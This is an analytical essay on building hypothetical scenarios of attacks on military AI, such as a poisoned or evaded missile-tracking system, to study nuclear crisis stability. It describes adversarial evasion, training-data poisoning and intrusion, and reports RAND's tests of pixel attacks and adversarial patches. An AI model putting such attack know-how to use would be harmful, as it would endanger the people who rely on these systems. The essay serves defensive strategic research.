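# Using scenarios of attacks on military AI to study strategic stability

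## What attack scenarios are and why strategists use them

An attack scenario is a hypothetical, step-by-step account of an attack on a military AI system and its consequences. Strategists write scenarios to examine a question, not to predict. In one invented case, two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, are in a crisis over a border. Red keeps some of its nuclear missiles on moving trucks so that no enemy can find them all at once. Blue tracks them with an AI system that combines satellite, radar and signals data. Blue's technicians then report that someone may have corrupted the system's training data. Blue's leaders have been relying on the system, but some of the missiles may not be where it shows them.

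This story helps researchers study conditional questions, such as whether Blue's leaders would wait or act on what they still believe they know if they stopped trusting their picture of the situation. Researchers can also ask what Red would see them doing, and whether a second, independent source of data or a telephone line to Red's capital would change the decision. They have to state what each answer depends on, which lets other people check or dispute those dependencies. They cannot use the story to work out how likely such an attack is or whether Blue and Red would end up at war.

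### Strategic stability and the second strike

Strategists usually study such a case to understand how the attack would affect strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage in peacetime. Some definitions cover only the incentive to strike first in a crisis. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, use this narrower definition in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), as does Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Horowitz adds that war can still occur when the balance is stable, but only if a government decides it has no other recourse.

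Crisis stability rests on the secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) take their test of stability from Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a balance is stable only if neither side's first strike could destroy the other's means of retaliation. Missiles on trucks and in submarines can survive a first strike because they are hard to find. An AI system that reliably found them would remove that protection, and a state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, counts finding these missiles among the especially destabilizing uses of AI.

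It is unclear how close anyone is to having such a system. Horowitz points out that knowing where a missile truck is at one moment does not destroy it. The attacker has to track all the trucks at once while the opponent tries to hide them, then pass their positions to weapons. By the time the weapons arrive, the trucks have moved. SIPRI's researchers expect large and varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term but see more danger for smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. However, Red cannot inspect Blue's system, so it acts on what it believes about it.

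The effect of an attack on Blue's system is therefore harder to predict than it looks. If the corrupted data have hidden some of Red's trucks, Red's second strike is safer than before, and a Red government that knew this might be calmer. But Blue's leaders can no longer see some of the weapons that could hit their cities. A writer who assumes from the start that any attack on a military AI system is destabilizing is assuming the answer to the question the scenario should examine.

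Arms-race effects take longer to appear. A state that thinks its rival is getting better at finding and hitting its missiles can build more of them, build different kinds, or widen the conditions under which it would use them. SIPRI's researchers think that worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one of the factors behind China's nuclear build-up. Legal limits on such competition have also weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). So even if the border crisis ends quietly, Red may order more trucks because it learned that Blue was following the ones it had.

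### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as the growth of a conflict past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. This definition is useful because it includes cases where Blue escalates without noticing. The literature usually distinguishes three kinds of escalation.

Accidental escalation happens when a conflict intensifies through an action that leaders did not order. For example, a software fault could make one of Blue's air-defence batteries fire on a Red aircraft.

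Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act has an effect on the other side that nobody foresaw. SIPRI's researchers note that the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy that disables one to win a conventional battle could lead Washington to believe that a nuclear strike is coming.

In deliberate escalation, leaders intensify a conflict knowing that they are doing so. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel to try to improve its position against a steady air campaign. RAND's analysts observe that the attempt failed because Israel stayed out of the war and the American-led coalition refused to start its ground offensive early.

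SIPRI's researchers count it as deliberate escalation when a state strikes first because its assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent. By that reasoning, if Blue attacks because a corrupted intelligence picture wrongly shows Red's missiles preparing to fire, the escalation is still deliberate, because Blue chose to attack even though its belief was false. Analysts who look only for malfunctions and runaway machines will therefore overlook much of what an attack on an AI system could do.

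Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* holds that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorization. The record on nuclear rivals is too short to rule out such a war, but a scenario that ends in a war nobody chose needs more justification. A scenario in which war follows from a leader's decision is easier to believe, and the main question is how the attack changed the information available to that leader.

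### Where militaries use AI that bears on nuclear decisions

Public discussion tends to start with an algorithm that launches missiles by itself. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow this idea, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. But he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems.

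A year later the boundary was less clear. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon, but they mentioned work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. These accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. AI is used most heavily in conventional forces and intelligence, and their output reaches the same leaders who would make decisions about nuclear weapons.

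Militaries are most cautious about using AI for early warning. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would estimate whether an object was likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude.

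Militaries routinely use AI for data merging, decision support and targeting. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American regional command was using the system by March 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for them in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. There is pressure for more speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers a tool built on software agents, which are programs that plan and act with little human direction.

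Blue's missile-tracking system has a close real counterpart. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was inviting companies to propose software for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The system is meant to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar and sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The system would send some of its output to human operators and some directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control processes.

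SIPRI's researchers divide decision-support systems, the software that assesses a situation or recommends options to a human who decides, into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe. Blue's system mostly describes. Even without recommending anything, a descriptive system can lead a decision-maker to an escalatory conclusion by the way it presents information.

### Evasion, data poisoning and intrusion

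An adversarial attack is a deliberate act that makes an AI system make mistakes or lose its users' trust. Technical papers often use the term only for attacks on a system's inputs. The broader definition is more useful for strategy because an enemy may also attack the system's training data or computers.

Evasion means altering what an AI system senses so that the system misclassifies it. Researchers have changed pixels in an image to make a classifier label a turtle a rifle, and a few pieces of tape have caused self-driving vehicles to run stop signs. Evasion used against Blue would make its system report a missile truck as an ordinary lorry. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or uses to form its picture of the world, so that, as Horowitz and colleagues put it, the system learns the wrong thing. Intrusion means breaking into the computers that run the system,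 where an intruder can alter its output, copy its secrets or shut it down. A scenario writer has to check separately how often each of these attacks works outside the laboratory.

SIPRI's researchers sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes the system's output wrong, an attack on confidentiality exposes its data, and an attack on availability takes it out of service when it is needed. These affect leaders in a crisis very differently. An outage is at least obvious. With stolen data, Red may learn exactly which of its trucks Blue can see, while Blue notices nothing. Poisoning can happen months before the crisis, and once Blue suspects it, Blue has reason to doubt everything the system has reported since. In the running example, suspicion alone is enough to cause difficulty, because the picture may be accurate and Blue's leaders would still have to decide whether to use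 it.

### Danks's argument about corrupted awareness

The philosopher David Danks gave the clearest statement of why this matters in a 2020 essay for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He notes that attacks on AI systems must be carefully constructed, so they are unlikely to arise by chance in everyday life. Military systems, however, face opponents with the time and ability to build such attacks, often on ground that those opponents control. Even so, he argues, the attacks need not be destabilizing. People are mostly immune to them, and a person who looks at the turtle sees a turtle, so a human in the loop can catch the system's error.

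The remedy works only where a person can examine the evidence, and Danks thinks this is often impossible in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Sensors produce more data than people can process, so AI has to sift it first. Some of this sifting now happens on the sensor itself, which may pass on only what it finds unusual and discard the original image. A person then no longer has the evidence needed to detect the trick. Even when the evidence survives, there may be no time to examine it. A military could insist on AI that explains its findings in enough detail for a person to check, but this narrows the choice of models and arguably limits their performance.

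He concludes that the attack to fear is one that corrupts what people believe about the situation while leaving the decision-making machinery alone. A president can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still exercise it based on false beliefs.

Danks considers the objection that deceiving military AI is nothing new, since armies have always deceived each other. He replies that ordinary deception never led an intelligence officer to mistake a turtle for a rifle, so AI makes possible different deceptions with different results. This reply is the weaker part of the essay, because a bizarre error is the kind a person is most likely to notice, if a person sees it. A plausible error is more dangerous, such as a report of three missile trucks in a likely location where there are only two.

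The main argument still holds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now makes nearly the same point about policy, saying it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do anything else. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI had any part in the assessment. Danks was, if anything, too optimistic about how well people check an AI's output when they get the chance. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully valid indicators.

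DIU asks bidders for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from, so at least one buyer believes a system can be fast and still provide evidence that people can check. If that works, Blue's analysts could trace a doubtful truck back to its source. Strategists can use a scenario to ask them whether they could do this for every truck during a crisis.

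### Why statistics and history give little help

Analysts would normally settle such questions with data, but hardly any exist. Horowitz notes that there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers have to train missile-warning algorithms on simulated ones. Researchers who study strategic stability have the same problem. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes a RAND study of three crises and conflicts between nuclear-armed major powers. The RAND researchers acknowledge that such powers have never fought a major war with each other and that their cases are not a comprehensive sample.

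The closest real cases offer only partial evidence of how attacks on military AI might affect strategic stability. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. The episode involved no machine learning or tampering by an adversary. In the 2026 war against Iran, a military used AI on a large scale, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to launch a second strike. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but their fighting in May 2025 lasted only a few days.

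Reasoning from first principles does not settle whether military AI makes crises more or less stable. An enemy could spoof AI used in early warning, but that AI may also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more minutes to think. Operators may trust AI too much, yet militaries are wary of weapons they cannot fully control. Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides and thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about which is right. He conjectures that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. A scenario cannot confirm that, but a researcher can write the same crisis twice, once with a state confident in its second strike and once with a state afraid of losing it, and see which events change.

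Strategists use scenarios for roughly this reason when they lack historical cases. In 2008, RAND analysts presented panels of experts with two invented crises, one over Taiwan and one about the collapse of Pakistan's government. James Johnson and others have already written fictional crises involving military AI, and SIPRI researchers call for more. They hope this work will inform hotlines, training for the people who use these systems, and ways of cross-checking sources. Shanahan is more guarded, calling exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient," because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems and no model or simulation can capture how NC3 as a whole would behave in a real crisis.

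### Scenario, forecast, wargame and counterfactual

People often confuse scenarios with three other things, the first of which is forecasts. A forecaster states what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events show whether the forecast was good. "There is a 5 per cent chance that someone poisons a missile-tracking system by 2030" is a forecast. The story of Blue and Red includes no probability. It can be worth writing even if its events are improbable, as long as they are possible and would matter, and it isn't refuted if they never happen.

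In a wargame, people play the two governments, and their choices change what happens next. The game needs a scenario to start from, which here describes the border crisis, the tracking system and the technicians' report. Blue's players then decide how Blue reacts, and they may ignore the warning altogether. A scenario can also be used without a wargame, but the drawback is that a single author or committee then makes every decision, including how Blue reacts.

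A historical counterfactual changes one fact about the past and traces what would have followed. For example, Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Researchers can check much of this claim because Petrov's superiors and the procedures they were meant to follow were real. An invented crisis between Blue and Red has no historical record, so the writer has to supply the procedures, the leaders' fears and the state of the missiles, and present them explicitly as assumptions that readers can dispute.

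## Choosing which attacks to examine

Before choosing an attack, a scenario writer has to decide which belief or policy it should test, because otherwise almost any disturbing story will seem to have shown something. Dewar and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-based planning*, gave the US Army a method that suits this step. Planners start from an existing plan and list the assumptions it depends on. In this method, an assumption is important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar later called such assumptions "load-bearing" and told planners to concentrate on those that plausible events could break. For each one, planners identify signs that it is failing, actions that would help keep it true, and preparations in case it fails. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

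Suppose Blue's policy is that AI may inform nuclear decisions because a human makes the decision and analysts can check the AI's tracking picture first. This assumes that the analysts will have the evidence and time to check. Before drafting any events, the writer should state what outcome would count against that assumption. For example, Blue's leaders might raise the alert level, move weapons or strike because of the tracking picture before anyone has traced the suspect data. Without this statement, the writer could conclude that the system is dangerous however the scenario ends, by treating a war as evidence of the danger and a peaceful ending as luck.

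### Gathering candidate cases

One way to collect candidate attacks is to bring AI researchers and nuclear specialists together. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, about the period up to 2040. The organizers assumed that future politics would be easier to foresee than future AI, so they opened the first workshop with four political scenarios:

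- New START collapses and Russia gains a significant lead over the United States in strategic nuclear arms.
- China reaches nuclear parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and persuades an invading Indian force to withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out and devastates its region.

Participants filled in each state's weapons, sensors and command systems, then looked for uses of AI that might interest it.

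At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's missile launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to generate convincing fakes, disagreed because its members thought most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could exploit this to hide their launchers. At the third workshop, participants from government and RAND suggested attacking the sensors and communications around the AI instead.

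These disagreements help in choosing cases. The camp Geist and Lohn call Complacents thinks the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI. Alarmists think AI could upset the balance, perhaps only because a rival believes the AI works, and many would keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. Subversionists focus on an enemy's ability to trick the AI, and their reasoning leads to two opposite cases. If a state is confident it can hide its launchers from an AI, it may trust its second strike again, which restores stability. But it may be more willing to launch a first strike if it is confident it can make its enemy's AI miss the attack.

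The workshops are poor evidence of how many experts hold each view. Many participants in the first workshop worked at RAND, and Geist and Lohn suspect they heard from too few Complacents because the AI engineers who attended were unusually interested in safety.

Writers can also work from a list of causal pathways, which may include cases that nobody in a particular room would have raised. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from a Washington think tank, names five ways in which military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries:

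- Many separate improvements add up to a Chinese military advantage.
- AI affects decision-making and the information that leaders receive.
- Militaries deploy uncrewed autonomous systems.
- AI improves intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.
- AI changes command, control and communications, or helps an enemy attack them.

Stokes, the report's lead author, suggested in testimony to a congressional commission that leaders may deploy drones more readily in a crisis because they expect fewer casualties (*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, 2024). AI that both strengthens and threatens command systems could also make leaders on each side fear that they must use their forces or lose them.

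Most of these pathways involve AI that works as intended, so the writer of an attack scenario has to ask what would happen if someone tampered with it. For example, leaders who sent drones because the risk seemed low might learn that an intruder has steered one across the border. The pathway through the overall military balance is less useful, since a single act of tampering would hardly shift that balance.

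The subject can be divided in more than one way. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) distinguishes between risks from the limits of algorithms and risks tied to particular missions, such as nuclear operations. Stokes adds a nuclear heading to the pathways and places the tracking of mobile missiles under it, although tracking would also fit under intelligence and surveillance.

Past false alarms are a third source, and they provide real procedures and sequences of events. A writer can take the Soviet alarm of 1983, keep the duty officer and the short time for judgment, and replace the malfunction with an intruder. Geist and Lohn note that officials might order retaliation for a phantom attack if such an alarm came during a crisis, which is a reason to set it during the confrontation between Blue and Red. However, no false alarm has yet led to nuclear war, so a writer who relies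 on them will mostly collect cases in which something stopped the error.

### A selection grid for Blue

These sources soon produce more cases than anyone can write up, and the cases tend to cluster around what the contributors already had in mind. A grid makes the gaps visible. The method, general morphological analysis, goes back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. Analysts break a problem into a few dimensions, list the possible values of each, and combine them. Blue's grid could look like this:

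| AI function | Kind of attack | Phase | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Evasion | Peace | Red |
| Missile tracking | Data poisoning | Crisis | Third party |
| Decision support | Intrusion | War | Unknown |
| Control of drones | | | |

Taking one value from each column gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The values in a column must not overlap, so they need careful definitions. "Phase" means when the attack first affects a decision, because someone may have poisoned the data years earlier. "Unknown" means that Blue has found tampering but cannot tell who did it. If Blue has noticed nothing, the writer enters the real attacker.

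Analysts then judge whether each pair of values is consistent and drop every combination that contains an inconsistent pair. Blue's grid has 63 pairs. Each of the other three columns forms 12 pairs with the AI functions column, and any two of those three form 9 pairs with each other. Judging pairs instead of whole combinations saves more work in larger grids. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a grid for Norwegian defence planning that combined actors, goals, methods and means in 768 ways. After 176 pair judgments, only 12 combinations remained, and the planners grouped them into six classes, ranging from strategic attack to crime.

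Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, accepts three grounds for striking out a pair: the two values contradict each other, they are highly implausible together in practice, or a norm rules them out. Blue's analysts could strike out three pairs on practical grounds:

- **Evasion by a third party.** Blue's AI is watching Red's forces in this crisis, and a third party has no access to Red's trucks and so cannot disguise them.
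- **Evasion by an unknown attacker.** If Blue finds a disguised missile truck, it knows whose truck it is.
- **Drones in peacetime.** The writer can assume that Blue flies its AI-controlled drones only once a crisis has begun.

The two evasion pairs remove 24 combinations and the drone pair removes another 7, which leaves 77.

Evasion attacks on decision-support software are worth keeping on the list, even though such software works from reports rather than camera images. Geist and Lohn point out that an enemy could mislead it by moving forces in a chosen pattern or releasing statements in a chosen order. Ritchey also advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird".

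Norms are a riskier reason to drop a case. If Blue's doctrine bars software from advising on nuclear use, an analyst might drop wartime decision support from the set. The set would then omit a breach of the policy, even though the purpose is to find out whether the policy would hold.

A single judgment can also remove a whole family of cases. The Norwegian group decided that no state could seize the entire country, because Russia was the only candidate and in their view lacked the capacity. That decision also eliminated every scenario of regime change. Johansen recommends checking how the result changes under different judgments. In Blue's grid, allowing evasion by a third party again would restore 11 combinations.

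The Norwegian planners eliminated more than 98 per cent of their combinations, but Blue's analysts have eliminated only 29 per cent. Most kinds of attack could affect most functions at most times, so the writer still has to choose. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, join two criteria: the cases should expose a policy's weaknesses, and they should differ widely from each other. Six cases that do this for Blue are:

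| Case | Function | Attack | Phase | Attacker | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected poisoning | Missile tracking | Data poisoning | Crisis | Unknown | Do leaders wait while analysts check? |
| Hidden trucks | Missile tracking | Evasion | Crisis | Red | Why does a successful attack leave the crisis calm? |
| False launch | Early warning | Intrusion | Crisis | Third party | Is there time to check at all? |
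| Harmless-looking moves | Decision support | Evasion | War | Red | Does Red come to think a first strike would go unnoticed? |
| Stray drones | Control of drones | Intrusion | War | Unknown | Does Red believe that Blue did not order the strike? |
| Stolen picture | Missile tracking | Intrusion | Peace | Red | Does Red build more missiles although Blue's data are accurate? |

Every value in the grid appears at least once, and any two cases differ in at least two columns. This is worth checking explicitly, because even sets of scenarios written by experts can be narrower than they look. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* that the storylines behind the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios were less diverse than they could have been.

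In the hidden-trucks case, the attack succeeds without causing escalation. Red disguises its trucks, Blue does not notice, and Red sees no need to fire early because it knows its missiles are safe. The set needs cases like this because readers can't work out what separates a dangerous attack from a harmless one if every case ends in escalation.

For the same reason, the three crisis cases should place Blue's weapons at the same distance from Red's trucks. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, covering one mobile launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads on submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight, but only one or two warheads on accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby. If Blue's forces were close to the border in one case and far away in another, Red's fear might come more from the distance than from the attack on the AI.

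The grid still omits some attacks, including physical damage to sensors, cables or data centres, which the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists among the ways to attack military AI. Adding physical damage as a fourth kind of attack would bring the total to 144 combinations before any are struck out. Johansen concedes that nobody can be certain a grid covers everything. According to Carlsen and Talebian, adding cases to the final set may cover more futures but also introduce redundant ones. The scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, whom Johansen cites, thinks decision-makers can handle four scenarios at most. Blue's analysts could therefore study all six and brief their leaders on fewer.

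### Choosing without probabilities

Analysts often rank dangers by risk, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a US-Chinese exchange published by the Brookings Institution, Sisson notes that analysts have no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any kind of AI-powered military crisis. She suggests that governments could instead set priorities by counting the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of military AI leads to a crisis, or by ranking systems according to how soon they will be ready for use.

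Counting the combinations in Blue's grid is an unreliable way to judge which attacks matter most. Once the excluded combinations are struck out, early warning, missile tracking and decision support each appear in 21, and drones appear in 14. If an analyst splits missile tracking into the analysis of satellite images, radar and signals, each of the three new functions gets 21 combinations. Tracking's share then rises from 21 out of 77 (27 per cent) to 63 out of 119 (53 per cent), which makes it look like the dominant danger although nothing about Blue, Red or the software has changed. Drones appear in the fewest combinations only because the writer assumed that they stay on the ground in peacetime. Counting also gives every combination equal weight, though one could be more probable than all the others together. It is even less reliable without a grid, because people think of more scenarios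 for dangers they can picture vividly.

Sisson acknowledges that people cannot foresee every scenario and that the resulting weights are incomplete. She also sees no reason to trust any one of her methods more than the others. She wants to help two governments agree on what to regulate, and counting cases is of some use for that if they settle the categories first. They could then ask how many of the listed cases a safeguard would address. Xiao (2025), responding from the Chinese side in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, values the work on a ranking mainly as a way to begin a technical dialogue.

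Ranking by readiness is easier to defend because analysts can observe contracts, tests and deployments. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese respondent, considers it perhaps the most practical method but warns that an immature technology may suddenly come into use. He proposes putting mature systems first while monitoring new ones. For Blue, ranking by readiness favours missile tracking because the Pentagon is already seeking software that merges similar kinds of data.

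A scenario writer can avoid assigning probabilities by using plausibility only to decide which cases to keep. The writer can then order those cases by asking whether the policy might fail in each one and whether the answer would change what Blue does. People can debate both questions without estimating how likely the attack is. The writer must not present the resulting order as a ranking of likelihood.

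### Worst-case, most-likely and most-informative cases

A worst case can show the limits of a safeguard where one failure would be intolerable. Among Blue's six cases, the worst is probably the false launch, because leaders may have only minutes to respond. But a writer can always make the case worse by shortening the warning or cutting the telephone line to Red's capital. Eventually no policy works, and the case no longer helps Blue choose between a better hotline and a second source of data.

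Most-likely cases suit training, maintenance and budgeting, since operators should practise for the failures they will probably meet. Choosing these cases requires ranking them at least roughly by probability. Blue may have such a ranking for routine outages, but it is unlikely to have one that covers the poisoning of a system that tracks nuclear missiles. Johansen objects that scenario sets built around visible trends and likely developments leave out the rare and extreme events, including wars, that defence planners exist to prepare for.

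In research on strategic stability, most of the cases should be ones whose outcome would change what someone believes or does. A good place to look for them is where competent people expect different outcomes. In the hidden-trucks case, a Complacent would expect little effect because Blue's tracking was never good enough to threaten Red. An Alarmist would expect Red to build more missiles or fire early because it fears the system anyway. A Subversionist would expect calm as long as Red trusts its disguise. To write the case, all three have to say what Red knows about Blue's system, and they may find that they disagree more about Red's confidence than about the software.

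An informative case may be very improbable, and readers can mistake it for a warning. Choosing cases on which experts disagree also fails when all the experts share the same mistaken assumption. Blue's analysts should therefore keep the false launch in the set even if everyone expects the same outcome, because it could show that an assumption nobody has questioned is wrong.

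## Checking that the attack is technically possible

After dropping the inconsistent combinations from their grid, Blue's analysts still need to check whether anyone could really poison the data behind a missile-tracking system. To do this, the writer draws up a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. It should also cover other ways the attacker could get the same result, and how likely the defender is to notice the attack.

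### Writing a threat model

The attacker's aim comes first because many published attacks have no plausible attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list run by the research organization MITRE. It repeatedly finds that success would not give a real attacker what they wanted, or that academics carried out the attack without malice and it is unclear who would do it in earnest. A military attacker wants a wrong label only as a means to an effect on the enemy. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that an attacker may also want to slow a system down or flood it with false alarms.

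Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to it and has to build a substitute to practise on. Real attackers usually have knowledge somewhere between these extremes.

Access can mean reaching the computers, the training data, or just the scene in front of the sensors. Red controls much of what Blue's satellites record on Red's territory. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to poison training data without breaking into anything. Militaries accept this risk when they keep their systems up to date by retraining them on what the sensors collect.

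The resources an attack requires include anything the attacker loses by acting, such as a spy or a way in that works only once. Simpler alternatives also matter, because an attacker has little reason to build an elaborate attack on an AI system if hiding equipment under a tarpaulin would work. The writer also needs to know whether and when the defender would notice the attack, because a defender who could simply repair the system in peacetime would have to decide how to respond during a crisis.

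For the running example, a threat model with Red as the attacker could look like this:

| Question | Entry for Red |
|---|---|
| Aim | Blue's system overlooks enough missile trucks for Red to keep its second strike |
| Knowledge | Red knows what kinds of sensors Blue uses and how its own trucks appear to them, but not how the model works |
| Access | Red can influence some of the data on which Blue retrains the system, but cannot change anything during the crisis |
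| Cost | Months of work by an intelligence service, and the loss of its access if Blue finds out |
| Alternatives | Tunnels, covers, decoys, more frequent moves |
| Detection | Unlikely until someone traces where the training data came from, which Blue's technicians do during the crisis |

The scenario's weak point is that Red already has other ways to hide trucks, so the writer has to explain why it would poison the AI system instead. One possible reason is that Red must hide each truck separately, while a corrupted system could overlook all trucks of the same type. If the writer cannot find a convincing reason, the scenario should change so that Red uses the easier method.

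Blue cannot tell who tampered with the data, so the writer needs a threat model for each suspect. A third party would have a different aim, perhaps to make Blue distrust its own data. That is easier than hiding trucks, because the attacker only has to leave signs of tampering that Blue will find. The technicians could also be wrong about the tampering, in which case the writer only has to check that a competent person could have made that mistake.

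### RAND's 2022 feasibility study

The most thorough public test of such attacks is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report for the Pentagon. It also has a Blue and a Red side. Blue, the US military, uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable Red asset. AI analyses the data, a fusion system combines the detections, and humans review the results. Red can hide the asset so that the AI misses it, or use decoys so that the AI detects an asset that isn't there.

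Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding. They also assumed that Red had to change the physical scene or the signal, because changing the data directly would require breaking into Blue's network, and an intruder there could do worse things than fool a classifier.

#### The image test

To measure how much Red's knowledge matters, the researchers trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked the network five times by altering the pixels, giving Red less information in some attacks than in others.

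| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common objects is right 10 per cent of the time, so with full knowledge of the network, Red pushed its accuracy slightly below chance. Red did nearly as well with no knowledge of the network. A writer therefore can't dismiss an attack just because Blue keeps its model secret.

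However, these figures do not apply to a missile tracker. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and Red could change every pixel. The researchers suspect that the pictures were also so alike that Red could easily build a close substitute for Blue's model. When they blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. They advise the Pentagon to run similar tests on the models it uses.

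Both of the defences tested had drawbacks. Blue could split its training data among three models and replace one after a leak, but each model learned from less data and scored only 10 to 12 per cent under the black-box attack. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective, but it also cut Blue's own accuracy by 20 per cent.

#### The drone trial

For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns (adversarial patches) to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They gave Red full knowledge of the three detection models that Blue used.

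When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to almost zero. The printed patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues infer that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from operational distances. Red might paint a patch that large beside a fixed site but could not fit one on a truck.

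They add that a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time would still let Blue's AI identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, since video has 30 frames a second. This calculation is less convincing because it assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, although neighbouring frames are almost identical. It also assumes continuous video. If Blue had only one satellite picture per pass, it would need 100 passes on average to spot the truck once. However, the size of the patch remains a serious obstacle, and satellites are much farther away than the drone was.

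#### Radar, voices and data fusion

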